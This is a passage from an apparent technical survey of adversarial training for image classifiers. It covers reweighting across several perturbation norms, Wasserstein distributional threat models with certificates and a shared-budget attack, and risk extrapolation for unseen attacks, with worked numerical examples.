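2. Compute the average loss under each attack.
3. Raise the weights of the attacks with the highest losses, and rescale so that the weights add up to one.
4. Update the model to lower the weighted loss.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues use an exponential update for the third step:

new wᵢ = wᵢ · exp(s · Rᵢ) / ( w₁ · exp(s · R₁) + … + wₖ · exp(s · Rₖ) )

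where s is the step size. Take three attacks with equal weights, losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a step size of 1. The exponentials are about 1.22, 1.35 and 1.65, which add up to 4.22. Dividing by that total gives new weights of about 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39.

If the losses never changed, ten updates would bring the weights to about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, and further updates would push the third towards 1. But the model trains mostly on the third attack, so that attack's loss normally falls, and its weight stops growing relative to the others once its loss is no higher than theirs.

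Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, used a gentler rule. They trained a network to recognise actions in videos, drawing a perturbation budget for each batch. Every ten passes through the data, they reset each budget's probability in proportion to its loss over the whole training set. In the example above, this rule would give weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which would stay the same as long as the losses stayed the same.

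Reweighting can only help if the network still has training losses to reduce. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found that large networks could fit the training examples of every group almost perfectly, and reweighting then made little difference to accuracy on new data. Reweighting helped once they regularised the networks more strongly or stopped training early. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks also fitted their training data perfectly, so they may have had the same problem.

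### Why the maximum jumps, and how to steady it

The weighted loss is linear in the weights, so an attacker who fully optimises them each round puts all the weight on the attack with the highest loss, however small the difference. Suppose two attacks have losses of 0.50 and 0.49. The model trains only on the first, and the losses become 0.48 and 0.52. In the next round it trains only on the second, which may undo the progress on the first.

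Xiao and colleagues observed that robust accuracy fluctuated between passes through the data under both the max strategy and MSD. Their analysis of a simple regression problem suggests another cause. Training against a norm-limited attack creates kinks in the loss, where its slope changes abruptly. L1 and L∞ attacks create kinks in different places, so training on both produces a loss with both sets.

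Wang, Zhang and colleagues steady the weights by penalising their distance from equality. The attacker's side of the problem becomes

max over w of [ w₁L₁ + … + wₖLₖ − (γ/2) · ‖w − 1/k‖² ]

where Lᵢ is the loss under attack i, and the last term adds up the squared differences between each weight and 1/k. For the losses 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the best weights are:

| γ | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
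|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

A small γ gives the max strategy, and a very large γ gives the avg strategy. The worst attack gets all the weight only if γ is no larger than the gap between the two highest losses, which is 0.2 here. In the example with two attacks, a γ of 1 would move the weights from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.48 and 0.52, so the model would keep training on both.

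Setting γ above zero also means the developer is preparing for an attacker who gives up some damage to keep the mix of attacks even. Few real attackers have that motive, so the penalty is mainly a way to make training work.

In practice, Wang, Zhang and colleagues take several small steps that adjust the weights and the perturbations together, rather than solving for the best weights directly. After each step they project the weights so that they still add up to one, and after the last step they update the model. They had no general proof that this procedure converges for neural networks.

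### What happened with mixed attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST against L∞ and L2 attacks. They kept the L∞ budget at 0.2 and varied the L2 budget. The table shows union accuracy for a small, simple network.

| Training | L2 budget 0.5 | L2 budget 2.0 | L2 budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 77.2% | 66.3% | 31.2% |
| L2 only | 11.7% | 69.1% | 57.8% |
| Avg | 73.7% | 72.2% | 49.5% |
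| Min-max weights | 75.6% | 73.4% | 50.5% |

The learned weights beat equal weights by one to two points at all three budgets. But training on both attacks was best only at the middle budget, where the two were about equally strong. With an L2 budget of 0.5, 99.98% of the L2 perturbations also fitted within the L∞ budget, so training on L2 attacks added nothing. With an L2 budget of 3.0, the L2 attack was much more damaging, and a network trained on it alone did seven points better than the one trained on both with learned weights.

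A developer who knew the budgets could therefore have chosen the right single attack in the first and third columns. Without that knowledge, choosing one attack would have been a large risk, since training on L2 alone gave the worst result in the first column and training on L∞ alone gave the worst in the third. Min-max weights were never far behind avg or the better single attack in the first two columns. In the third, they avoided the worst result but did much worse than training on L2 alone.

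The weight on the L2 attack grew with the L2 budget. The two attacks had about equal weight at a budget of 2.0, and in a second network the L2 attack dominated training from about 2.5 upwards. A developer can use the weights to see which attack currently limits the model's robustness, but not which attacks people use, because the weights depend only on the losses.

By 2021, the same group had tried the method on the three-norm benchmark of Maini and colleagues. Union accuracy rose from 58.4% with MSD to 64.1% with the weighted method on MNIST, and from 47.0% to 48.7% on CIFAR-10. All of these figures were lower under AutoAttack, but the weighted method still beat MSD, by 46.2% to 44.1% on CIFAR-10. Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 had therefore come from how MSD searches for perturbations, and adaptive weights added about two points.

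### Computation and accuracy on ordinary inputs

Running every attack on every batch makes training compute grow in proportion to the number of attacks. Updating the weights takes little compute by comparison. In the three-norm experiments, the weighted method took only 1.15 times as long as avg or max, but those strategies already run all three attacks. MSD saves some compute because its trial steps share one gradient.

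Running all 21 attacks at every training step is impractical, so Wang, Wei and colleagues, who measured the conflicts between these attacks, choose one attack per step. They treat the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler learning which of several slot machines pays best. An attack scores well if its own loss has fallen quickly when they train on it and the losses under other attacks have tended to fall too. Rarely used attacks get a bonus so that the estimates stay up to date.

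This rule departs from the min-max principle because it chooses attacks more often when training is making progress on them, rather than simply because their loss is high. It suits a developer who wants good results across many attacks, but it gives no particular protection against someone who finds the worst one.

Accuracy on unaltered inputs also falls. In Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, MSD classified 81.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90.2% for training on L2 attacks alone. The drop was much larger on Kinfu and Vidal's unaltered videos, where the undefended network was 92.3% accurate, a network trained at a single L∞ budget of 8 was 64.1% accurate, and the one trained with adaptive budgets was 54.5% accurate. But against attacks with a budget of 12, the adaptive-budget network was 18.7% accurate, compared with 13.6% for the single-budget network.

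Kinfu and Vidal got even better results with a simpler schedule that gradually raised the budget from 0 to 12 during training. Accuracy was 61.1% on ordinary videos and 21.0% at a budget of 12, and the schedule also beat the adaptive version at every other budget they tested. Adapting to the losses therefore doesn't guarantee a better model, even against the attacks that the weights cover.

### Attacks that are too strong, and attacks in combination

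Suppose one attack on the list is so strong that no model can resist it. On CIFAR-10, the model's cross-entropy loss under that attack might never fall below 2.3, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability. If its losses under the other two attacks are 0.5 and 0.8, the unpenalised maximum puts all the weight on the strongest attack. The model may then learn to give every class equal probability and lose the robustness it could have had against the other two.

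A penalty keeps some weight on the other attacks, but only if γ is large compared with the gap between the losses. The developer could also subtract from each loss the best loss that a model trained on that attack alone achieves, so that the weights depend only on the avoidable part of each loss, but this requires training a separate model for each attack. The simplest remedy is to leave the attack off the list or lower its budget, and report that the model has no defence against it. Each of these choices changes which attacker the model is prepared for.

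Every input in a mix comes from one attack, but a real attacker might apply two to the same image. Tramèr and Boneh tested this with an attacker who uses part of the allowance for a rotation and shift and the rest for an L∞ perturbation. For their CIFAR-10 network trained with the max strategy, accuracy fell from 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one type for each image to 56.0% when the attacker could combine them. On MNIST it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

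Combining L∞ and L1 perturbations in the same way did less damage, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for a linear classifier, splitting the budget between two norms gives the attacker no advantage over using the better one. Neural networks are often close to linear near an image, which would explain the small drop. The proof doesn't cover rotations and shifts, because they don't work by adding a small vector to the image.

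### Results from 2026

Most robust models are still trained against one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that accuracy under the worst of several norms was 23.5 points lower, on average, than accuracy under L∞ attacks, and the average over the norms was 12.3 points lower. L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging to the models it examined most closely, all of which were trained on L∞ attacks.

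On CIFAR-10, *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy for a small standard network at two sets of budgets, one with an L∞ budget of 2/255 and the other with 8/255. It improves on an existing method for training on several norms by adding a penalty on the statistics of the network's parameters.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) has some of the highest recent figures on harder datasets. It routes each image among several expert networks according to the image's content. The table compares its union accuracy over L1, L2 and L∞ attacks with that of MSD and a newer method, ERMC.

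| Dataset | MSD | ERMC | Robust CurveMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | 15.21% | 15.86% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 classes of larger photographs) | 35.84% | 37.52% | 39.65% |

Six years after Maini and colleagues introduced MSD, newer methods improve on it by three to four points. On CIFAR-100, an attacker who can choose among the three norms for each image still succeeds more than 80% of the time.

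## Attackers who spread a perturbation budget unevenly across inputs

In the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, every image has its own perturbation budget. If an attacker needs only a quarter of that budget to make the model misclassify one image, the attacker can't use the rest on other images. A distributional threat model instead limits how far the whole distribution of inputs may move, so the attacker can perturb images that are easy to get misclassified less and the others more.

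### Wasserstein distance

Such a limit requires a distance between distributions. Imagine two distributions as two ways of heaping up the same sand. A transport plan lists how much sand to carry from each spot in the first arrangement to each spot in the second, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. For an order p, it is

W_p(D, Q) = min over plans of ( E[ ‖x′ − x‖^p ] )^(1/p)

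where the plan carries each input x from D to an input x′ in Q. The norm measures the change to one input, and the order determines how to combine the changes to different inputs:

- Order 1 takes their average.
- Order 2 takes their root mean square: square them, average the squares, take the root.
- Order ∞ takes the largest.

Suppose D has two equally likely inputs at 0 and 10 on a line, and Q has two at 1 and 14. The plan that moves the inputs least takes 0 to 1 and 10 to 14. The distance between D and Q is therefore 2.5 for order 1, about 2.9 for order 2 and 4 for order ∞. Moving 0 to 14 and 10 to 1 would also produce Q, but the inputs would move 11.5 on average. Work on attacks usually treats a change of label as an infinite distance, so every input keeps its true label.

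The distributions within a distance δ of D form an ambiguity set. If the distance is an f-divergence, the set contains only distributions that reweight the inputs D already produces. A Wasserstein set also contains distributions that produce new inputs, so it can describe an attacker who alters images.

Staib and Jegelka proved in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017) that the order-∞ set gives exactly the pointwise threat model. If no input may move further than δ, the attacker does best by moving each one to the point within δ where the model's loss is highest. For lower orders, the attacker can still use any pointwise attack, because moving every input by at most δ also keeps the average distance moved within δ. The largest risk is therefore at least as high as in the pointwise model.

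### Four images and one budget

Suppose four images lie 2, 6, 10 and 20 units from the nearest point where a model makes a mistake. The table shows what an attacker can do with a budget of 8.

| The budget limits | Total available | Images broken | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest move (order ∞) | 8 for each image | The first two | – |
| The root mean square (order 2) | 4 × 8² = 256 squared units | The first three | 4 + 36 + 100 = 140 |
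| The average (order 1) | 4 × 8 = 32 units | The first three | 2 + 6 + 10 = 18 |

The pointwise attacker breaks two images with moves of 2 and 6, which use only 40 of the 256 squared units. The order-2 attacker breaks a third image with part of the remainder. With a root-mean-square budget of about 3.2, the amount the pointwise attacker used, the order-2 attacker would also break only two, so the extra damage comes from budget that the pointwise attacker cannot use.

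Causing an error on the fourth image takes 400 squared units of budget, and the order-2 attacker has 116 left. If the images stand for a distribution, the attacker can move 116/400, or 29%, of the fourth image's probability and leave the rest in place, which raises the error rate from 75% to about 82%. An image in an actual dataset can't be split this way, but Staib and Jegelka note that the worst case needs to split at most one image, which has little effect in a large dataset.

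Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, identify dividing the budget among images as a fractional knapsack problem, in which items can be split to fit a limited capacity. The attacker first perturbs the images that need the smallest change to be misclassified, then uses any remaining budget on part of the next image's probability mass.

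Higher orders penalize large moves more heavily. In the example, the attacker can break all of the third image at order 6 but not at order 7. As the order grows, the result approaches the pointwise result.

### Which classifier resists best

Hu and colleagues showed that, for f-divergence sets, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. With Wasserstein sets, two classifiers with the same ordinary error can have different worst-case errors, because the worst case also depends on how close each correctly classified input is to being misclassified.

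Suppose model A has the distances from the example (2, 6, 10 and 20) and model B has a distance of 5 for every image. Both classify all four unaltered images correctly. The table shows their worst-case error rates when the budget limits the average distance the attacker moves the images.

| Average budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
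| 5 | 77.5% | 100% |

For small budgets, Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved that on a finite dataset

worst-case error = ordinary error + δ / (distance from the nearest correctly classified input to a mistake)

This gives 0.25/2 = 12.5% for model A and 0.25/5 = 5% for model B. With a small enough budget, DRO therefore picks the classifier with the lowest ordinary error. If several tie, it picks the one with the largest minimum distance from a correctly classified input to a mistake. With larger budgets, it maximises the average distance over some fraction of the inputs, those nearest to a mistake. This is the conditional value at risk again, applied to distances instead of losses.

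### Replacing the budget with a price

For a neural network, nobody has a list of distances to work from. The inputs also share one budget, so perturbing one more leaves less for the rest. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) replaces the shared budget with a penalty of γ per unit of squared distance, so each input can again be treated separately.

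The derivation takes three steps:

1. For any distribution Q within the order-2 budget δ, the squared distance W₂(D, Q)² is at most δ². So the risk under Q is at most γδ² + [ risk under Q − γ · W₂(D, Q)² ].
2. Let the attacker maximise the bracket over all distributions, including those outside the budget. This can only increase it.
3. Without a shared limit, a move on one input no longer affects what the attacker can do to another. The maximum of the average therefore equals the average of separate maxima.

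The result is

worst-case risk ≤ γδ² + E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ φ(x, y) ]

where φ(x, y) = max over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² ]

The attacker moves each input to the point where the loss minus the penalty for moving it is highest. For continuous losses, the two sides of the inequality are equal when γ is chosen to minimize the right side.

For the four images, each mistake counts as a loss of 1, so breaking an image at distance d gains the attacker 1 minus a penalty of γd². When γ is 0.005, the attacker gains by breaking only the first three. The bound is 0.005 × 64 plus the average of 0.98, 0.82, 0.5 and 0, which comes to 89.5%. When γ is 0.0025, the bound falls to 82.25%, which is exactly the worst case from before. When γ is 0.01, it is 104%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

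### The training loop, and why smoothness matters

Sinha and colleagues choose the price before training. They measure afterwards how far the inputs moved, so they don't choose δ directly. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training input x with its label y.
2. Start from x and climb the gradient of L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² to find x′. They used 15 steps.
3. Hold x′ fixed and update θ to lower L(θ, x′, y).

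The loop resembles adversarial training with PGD, except that a penalty gradually slows each perturbation, whereas PGD stops it at a fixed boundary. An input whose loss rises steeply will move further than one whose loss barely changes. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

Step 2 is reliable only if the penalty curves more sharply than the loss. Suppose that moving an input by a distance t raises its loss by t + 2t². If the penalty is 3t², the attacker's net gain is t + 2t² − 3t² = t − t², which has a single peak at t = 0.5. If the penalty is 12t², the peak is at t = 0.05. If the penalty is only t², the net gain is t + t², which keeps rising, so the attacker moves the input as far as the range of pixel values allows.

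A real loss has a more complicated shape, but the same principle holds if it is smooth, meaning its gradient can't change faster than some fixed rate. A large enough penalty on perturbations then leaves the attacker's objective with one peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Sinha and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, training approaches a point where the gradient of the robust objective is nearly zero, at a rate similar to that of ordinary training. With a smaller penalty, the attacker's objective may have several peaks, and gradient ascent can stop at one that isn't the highest.

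Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative values to zero and so create kinks in the loss. Finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. Sinha and colleagues instead used exponential linear units, which have a similar shape but bend smoothly.

A high penalty on moving inputs also keeps the moves small. On MNIST, with a penalty of about 0.37, the objective had the shape the method requires for 98% of the training images. With half that penalty, it lacked that shape for more than 10% of them, and the paper says the method then becomes a heuristic like the others.

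Their experiments showed the same limit. Under small perturbations, their network was at least as robust as networks they had trained with FGSM or PGD, but it did worse under large ones than networks trained on L∞ attacks, especially when the attack was also L∞.

### What the certificate covers

Because the bound holds for every distribution within the budget, it can serve as a certificate. A developer computes φ for each training input, averages the results and adds γδ². With high probability, the true worst-case risk is at most this total plus an allowance for sampling error. The certificate is tightest when δ² equals the average squared distance that the training attack moved the inputs with that value of γ.

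The allowance shrinks as the training set grows but also depends on how many different functions the network can represent. Sinha and colleagues warn that the allowance may be too large for practical use where security is critical, and they left it out of the certificates they plotted.

A second version avoids the allowance by averaging φ over a given set of test inputs, but it covers attacks on those inputs only. Both versions also require the true maximum in φ. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the total is only an estimate, and the worst-case risk could exceed it.

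A developer can turn the certificate's limit on average loss into a limit on the error rate. When a model misclassifies an input, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least 0.69. If the certificate limits the average loss to 0.2, the error rate is at most 0.2/0.69, or about 29%. This limit also holds for pointwise attackers with the same L2 budget, because the order-2 set includes every attack they can make.

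### Training with a separate budget for each image

Staib and Jegelka kept the shared budget instead of replacing it with a penalty. Their algorithm stores how much of the budget each training image currently uses. For each batch, it adds up the stored amounts, finds a damaging way to divide the total among the batch's images, saves the new amounts and updates the model.

On MNIST, every image started with a budget of 0.1. The budgets varied widely at order 2 and clustered around 0.1 as the order rose towards 7, as the theory predicts.

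In Staib and Jegelka's comparison, the network most robust to a multi-step pointwise attack was the one trained on that attack, not one of their own models. They suggest that their algorithm may not have found the best solution, or that a model prepared for the stronger attacker may give up some pointwise robustness. The second explanation is compatible with their theorem, which bounds a model's pointwise risk by its distributional risk but doesn't imply that training against the distributional attacker gives the lowest pointwise risk. Because the test used a pointwise attack, it didn't measure whether their models resisted the distributional attacker they were trained against.

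### An attack with a shared budget

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that even papers that trained models against distributional attackers had tested them only with pointwise attacks. The researchers built a distributional attack from a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as linear near each image.

Let gᵢ be the size of the gradient on image i, or how much the loss rises per unit of movement. For a small order-2 budget, the most damaging moves are

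move on image i = δ · gᵢ / √(average of g²)

For two images with gradients of 1 and 3, an attacker who spreads the budget unevenly moves them by about 0.45δ and 1.34δ, raising the average loss by about 2.24δ. A pointwise attacker would move both by δ and raise the average loss by 2δ.

The full attack repeats this calculation many times, much like PGD:

1. Compute the gradient for every image in the test set.
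2. Move each image in the direction that raises its loss fastest, with larger steps where the gradient is larger.
3. If the test set as a whole exceeds the budget, bring it back within the limit.

At order ∞, the attack uses the same step size for every image and is exactly PGD. Bai and colleagues ran 50 rounds on each network, which took 1 to 12 hours on one GPU.

### Wasting the budget on mistakes

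This attack performs badly with the usual losses. Cross-entropy keeps rising after the model has made a mistake, and it tends to rise fastest there. A small change in the true label's score affects the loss about a hundred times as much when the model gives that label a probability of 1% as when it gives it 99%. The attack therefore uses much of its budget making wrong answers worse, which creates no new errors. This does no harm in a pointwise attack, because budget can't be moved from an image that is already misclassified to another.

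Bai and colleagues also tried the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that AutoAttack uses. It is the negative of the true label's lead over the highest-scoring other label, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the true label scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The loss reaches zero when the lead disappears and can become positive once the answer is wrong.

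Their rectified version, ReDLR, is zero for every misclassified image, so these images have no gradient and the attack does not change them further. The table shows the average accuracy of RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | L∞, δ = 8/255 | L2, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (pointwise) | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Order 2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Order 2, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
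| Order 2, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

Replacing the pointwise budget with a shared one lowered accuracy by about 12 points for L∞ and 14 for L2, but only when the attack used the right loss. An order-2 attacker could always have used AutoAttack's perturbations, so the 79.00% figure reflects how poorly the attack using the DLR loss allocated the budget, not the networks' robustness.

The order-2 figures come from a single new attack, so better attacks would probably lower them and widen the gap.

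### A faster estimate

Bai and colleagues also found a way to estimate robust accuracy without a full attack. Suppose a model is 90% accurate, with an average loss of 0.2 on the images it gets right and 3 on those it gets wrong. Its overall loss is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.48. If the worst attack raises this to 1.04 and the averages for right and wrong answers stay the same, accuracy must have fallen to 70%, because 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.04.

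The first-order approximation predicts how much the average loss will rise using one calculation of the gradients. For a batch of 100 images, the estimates took 0.17 to 1.46 seconds, depending on the network, while AutoAttack took 175 to 2,369 seconds.

The estimate is a lower bound on robust accuracy only for small budgets, where attacks rarely succeed and the loss is nearly linear. At the standard pointwise budget of 8/255, some estimates were higher than the accuracy AutoAttack measured. The estimate is therefore useful for quick comparisons at small budgets, but it isn't a guaranteed lower bound at 8/255.

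### Fine-tuning robust models

The 2023 work proposed two training methods but didn't test them. A 2025 follow-up introduced a short extra round of training for already trained models and tested it on various RobustBench models. The extra training improved robustness to order-2 attackers and kept pointwise robustness at its original level.

The gains were smaller for models whose original training had used 20 to 100 million synthetic images. Some of those models still improved when the extra training used only the 50,000 original images. A developer with a strong pointwise model may therefore be able to add some protection with little extra computation, without retraining from scratch or losing the robustness the model already has.

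### Who can pool a budget

A shared budget makes sense if something limits the attacker's total, such as effort. Someone with 40 hours to disguise a batch of malware can spend ten minutes on most files and a day on the hardest. The distance should then measure hours of work, which may have little to do with the number of changed bytes or pixels. A monitoring system that checks only average properties of the traffic would also impose a shared limit.

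Pooling the budget across inputs makes less sense if a person or a filter inspects each input separately. A guard who sees one suspicious photograph won't excuse it because the previous nine were untouched. The attacker then needs to keep every change small, so the pointwise model is more accurate. An attacker who needs only one success also has no reason to pool the budget, and will send the image that most easily fools the model.

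Pooling the budget also requires knowledge. Bai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both the network and the data distribution, and their attack adjusts the whole test set at once. An attacker who sends images one at a time can use a simpler rule, which follows from the penalty on perturbation size in Sinha and colleagues' derivation. The attacker perturbs an image only if the squared size of the perturbation needed to cause a mistake is below some threshold. In the four-image example, any threshold between 100 and 400 squared units selects the first three. But choosing a good threshold still requires some idea of how far typical images are from a mistake.

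The shared budget also helps a developer who doesn't know how large the attacks will be. If half the attackers use a pointwise budget of 4 and half use 10.5, their root mean square is just under 8, so an order-2 set with a budget of 8 covers the group as a whole. The worst case will be too pessimistic for this group, because it assumes that the large perturbations always go to the images that need them.

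### How large the changes become

Researchers chose 8/255 as a pointwise budget partly because such changes are hard to see. A shared budget of the same size allows much larger ones. If the attacker leaves most images alone and perturbs the rest equally, an order-2 budget of 8/255 permits the following changes to each:

| Share of images perturbed | Change to each pixel |
|---|---|
| All | 8/255 |
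| Half | 11/255 |
| One in 10 | 25/255 |
| One in 100 | 80/255 |

In a test set of 10,000 images, the attacker could completely replace one image and stay within the budget because the average perturbation would still be small. Anyone who saw that image would notice the change.

A large enough change can also make the original label wrong. When Sinha and colleagues perturbed digits until their network misclassified them, the altered images often looked to a person like the digit the network now predicted. If an 8 now looks like a 3, "3" is the right answer, and counting it as an error makes the model seem weaker than it is. Sinha and colleagues add that L∞ attacks with a large budget can make images unrecognisable, and they doubt that defences built around this norm offer much reassurance against visible attacks.

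A developer could limit the change to each image as well as the shared budget. With a root-mean-square budget of 8 and a limit of 12 on any single move, the attacker in the example still breaks three images but cannot break the fourth. Lowering the limit to 9 also protects the third. Such a limit would presumably shrink the 12-point drop that Bai and colleagues measured, by an amount that depends on how much of the drop came from very large changes.

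### Choosing the radius

One way to set δ, from statistical theory, is to make the set of distributions large enough to contain the true one with high confidence. The required radius shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/n), where N is the number of examples and n the number of features. With 10 features, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. With the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, it takes 2³⁰⁷² times as much, so the formula is impractical for such images.

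The formula also accounts only for sampling error, not for an attacker. Developers often use cross-validation instead, training with several radii and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This accounts for an attacker only if the held-out data contain realistic attacks, and the developer has to choose how strong those attacks are.

Which model looks best can depend on the average budget. Model B did better than model A at average budgets below 3 and worse above 3. The advice of Scionis and colleagues to compare models over a range of budgets therefore applies to shared budgets too.

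### Combining both kinds of limit

Sampling error and attackers can each have a set of their own. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, use an order-1 Wasserstein set for the difference between the training data and the true distribution, then let a pointwise attacker perturb every input drawn from it. The problem is

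min over θ of [ max over Q within δ of the data of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼Q [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + η, y) ] ]

Their reason is that adversarial training overfits badly, so a model may resist attacks on its training data but not on new inputs. They argue that raising ε doesn't solve this, because the pointwise set doesn't account for errors in the labels and would need a very large radius to account for sampling error. Their order-1 set lets labels change at a finite cost.

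The inner problem is easy to solve for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, so the worst perturbation lowers the true label's score by exactly ε times a norm of the weights. The loss remains convex, so standard software can solve the whole problem exactly, which isn't possible for a neural network.

A set large enough to contain the true distribution may also contain many implausible ones. Selvi and colleagues therefore draw a second Wasserstein set around auxiliary data, such as synthetic examples or data from another source, and keep only the distributions in both sets. The resulting problem is NP-hard, so they solve an approximation.

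They tested the methods on ten standard datasets under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.05. Using both sets gave the lowest average error on every dataset, and the version with one Wasserstein set came second. Ordinary adversarial training did worse than either.

The comparison between one Wasserstein set and two is uneven, because the auxiliary data came from a generator fitted to three times as many real examples as the training set contained. The two-set method also beat adversarial training on a mixture of the same real and synthetic data, which is a fairer comparison. All the experiments assumed that the developer knew the attack's norm and budget, so the Wasserstein sets protected against unrepresentative data, but the pointwise budget still had to match the attacker's.

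## Attacks that were not used in training

Training against the worst mix of known attacks protects a model only while attackers use those attacks. Suppose a model has error rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under three known attacks. No mix of the three can raise its error rate above 0.5, but a fourth attack might make it fail every time.

Zou and Liu (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, put this gap into a bound. They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in risk that any model of a given type could have between them. Take the mix of known distributions that is nearest to the new one. The model's risk under that mix is at most its highest known risk, so

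risk under the new distribution ≤ highest known risk + distance to the nearest mix

Zou and Liu's full bound contains the same distance, along with the average training risk and other terms, including one for sampling error. Training can lower the other terms but not the distance, which a developer can't measure without examples of the new attack. Any defence against unknown attacks therefore has to assume something about how they resemble the known ones.

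### Letting some weights go negative

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) assumed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that future shifts will go in the same directions as the differences between training distributions, but further. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), comes from domain generalisation, in which developers train a model on several kinds of data, or domains, and hope it does well on another kind.

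Krueger and colleagues give an example with coloured digits. In one training set, 80% of the green digits are 5 or higher, and in the other, 90% are. An ordinary mix of the two sets gives a figure between 80% and 90%. Weights of −0.5 on the first set and 1.5 on the second give 95%. Weights of 8 and −7 give 10%, which reverses the pattern. The researchers used this reversed set for testing.

REx still requires the weights to add up to one, but each may fall to some negative limit w_min. With k attacks, the worst case takes two steps to find:

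1. Give every attack the lowest weight, w_min. This leaves 1 − k·w_min to hand out.
2. Give all of the remainder to the attack with the highest risk, since any other choice would lower the total.

The result is

worst case = (1 − k·w_min) · maxᵢ Rᵢ + w_min · (R₁ + … + Rₖ)

If the risks are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and no weight can go below w_min = −0.5, the worst-case weights are −0.5, −0.5 and 2. They give a risk of −0.1 − 0.15 + 1 = 0.75, whereas a mix without negative weights can't exceed 0.5. Setting w_min to zero gives group DRO again.

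This objective can favour equal risks over lower ones. A model with a risk of 0.6 under all three attacks has a worst case of 0.6, so REx prefers it to the model above, which does better under every attack. Krueger and colleagues accept that REx may have to raise the risk where a model does best. This makes sense if the risks are uneven because the model relies on something that a shift could reverse, such as the colour of a digit. It makes less sense if some of the data are just noisier, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx can then make a model's predictions equally bad everywhere.

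Negative weights can also describe distributions that no attacker could produce. Extrapolating from the two sets of coloured digits gives another possible set, because both contain the same kinds of image in different proportions. Different attacks, however, mostly produce different images. If only one attack produces a certain altered image, a weight of −0.5 on that attack gives the image a negative probability. The formula can even give an impossible "worst-case" error rate, such as 1.55 for error rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The figure of 0.75 is therefore a target for training, and a new attack could still exceed it.

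### A penalty on the variance of the risks

In practice, Krueger and colleagues preferred a variant called V-REx, which they found simpler, more stable and more effective. Up to a rescaling of β, it is

min over θ of [ average of the Rᵢ(θ) + β · variance of the Rᵢ(θ) ]

The variance is half the mean squared gap between pairs of risks, so it is zero only when all the risks are equal. For risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it is about 0.016. With β = 10, the objective is 0.333 + 0.156 = 0.489. A model with a risk of 0.4 under every attack has a lower V-REx objective, 0.4, despite its higher average risk.

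The penalty stands in for negative weights because of how it changes the gradient. When the developer updates the model, attack i counts with a weight of

(1/k) · ( 1 + 2β · (Rᵢ − average risk) )

In the example, these weights are −0.56, 0.11 and 1.44, which add up to one before rounding. The negative weight means that the update raises the loss under the easiest attack. Unlike the weights in the exact worst case, these change gradually as the risks change, so training doesn't jump from one attack to another. As β grows, or as w_min falls, both versions of REx approach a constraint that the risks be exactly equal.

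The step from the worst case to the variance is loose. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) objected that V-REx lacked theoretical support and proposed a slightly different penalty to provide that support.

### Doubts from ordinary data

On the coloured digits with the reversed pattern, V-REx was 68.7% accurate, compared with 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ordinary training on the pooled data. But the settings for this experiment came from earlier work that had tuned them on the test set. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings using only the training domains, V-REx and ordinary training had accuracies within one percentage point of each other on all four datasets they tried.

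That fits a broader result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. The methods included ordinary training and group DRO, but not REx. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three procedures they used to choose settings. When they chose settings on the training domains, group DRO did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 65.5% against 67.0%.

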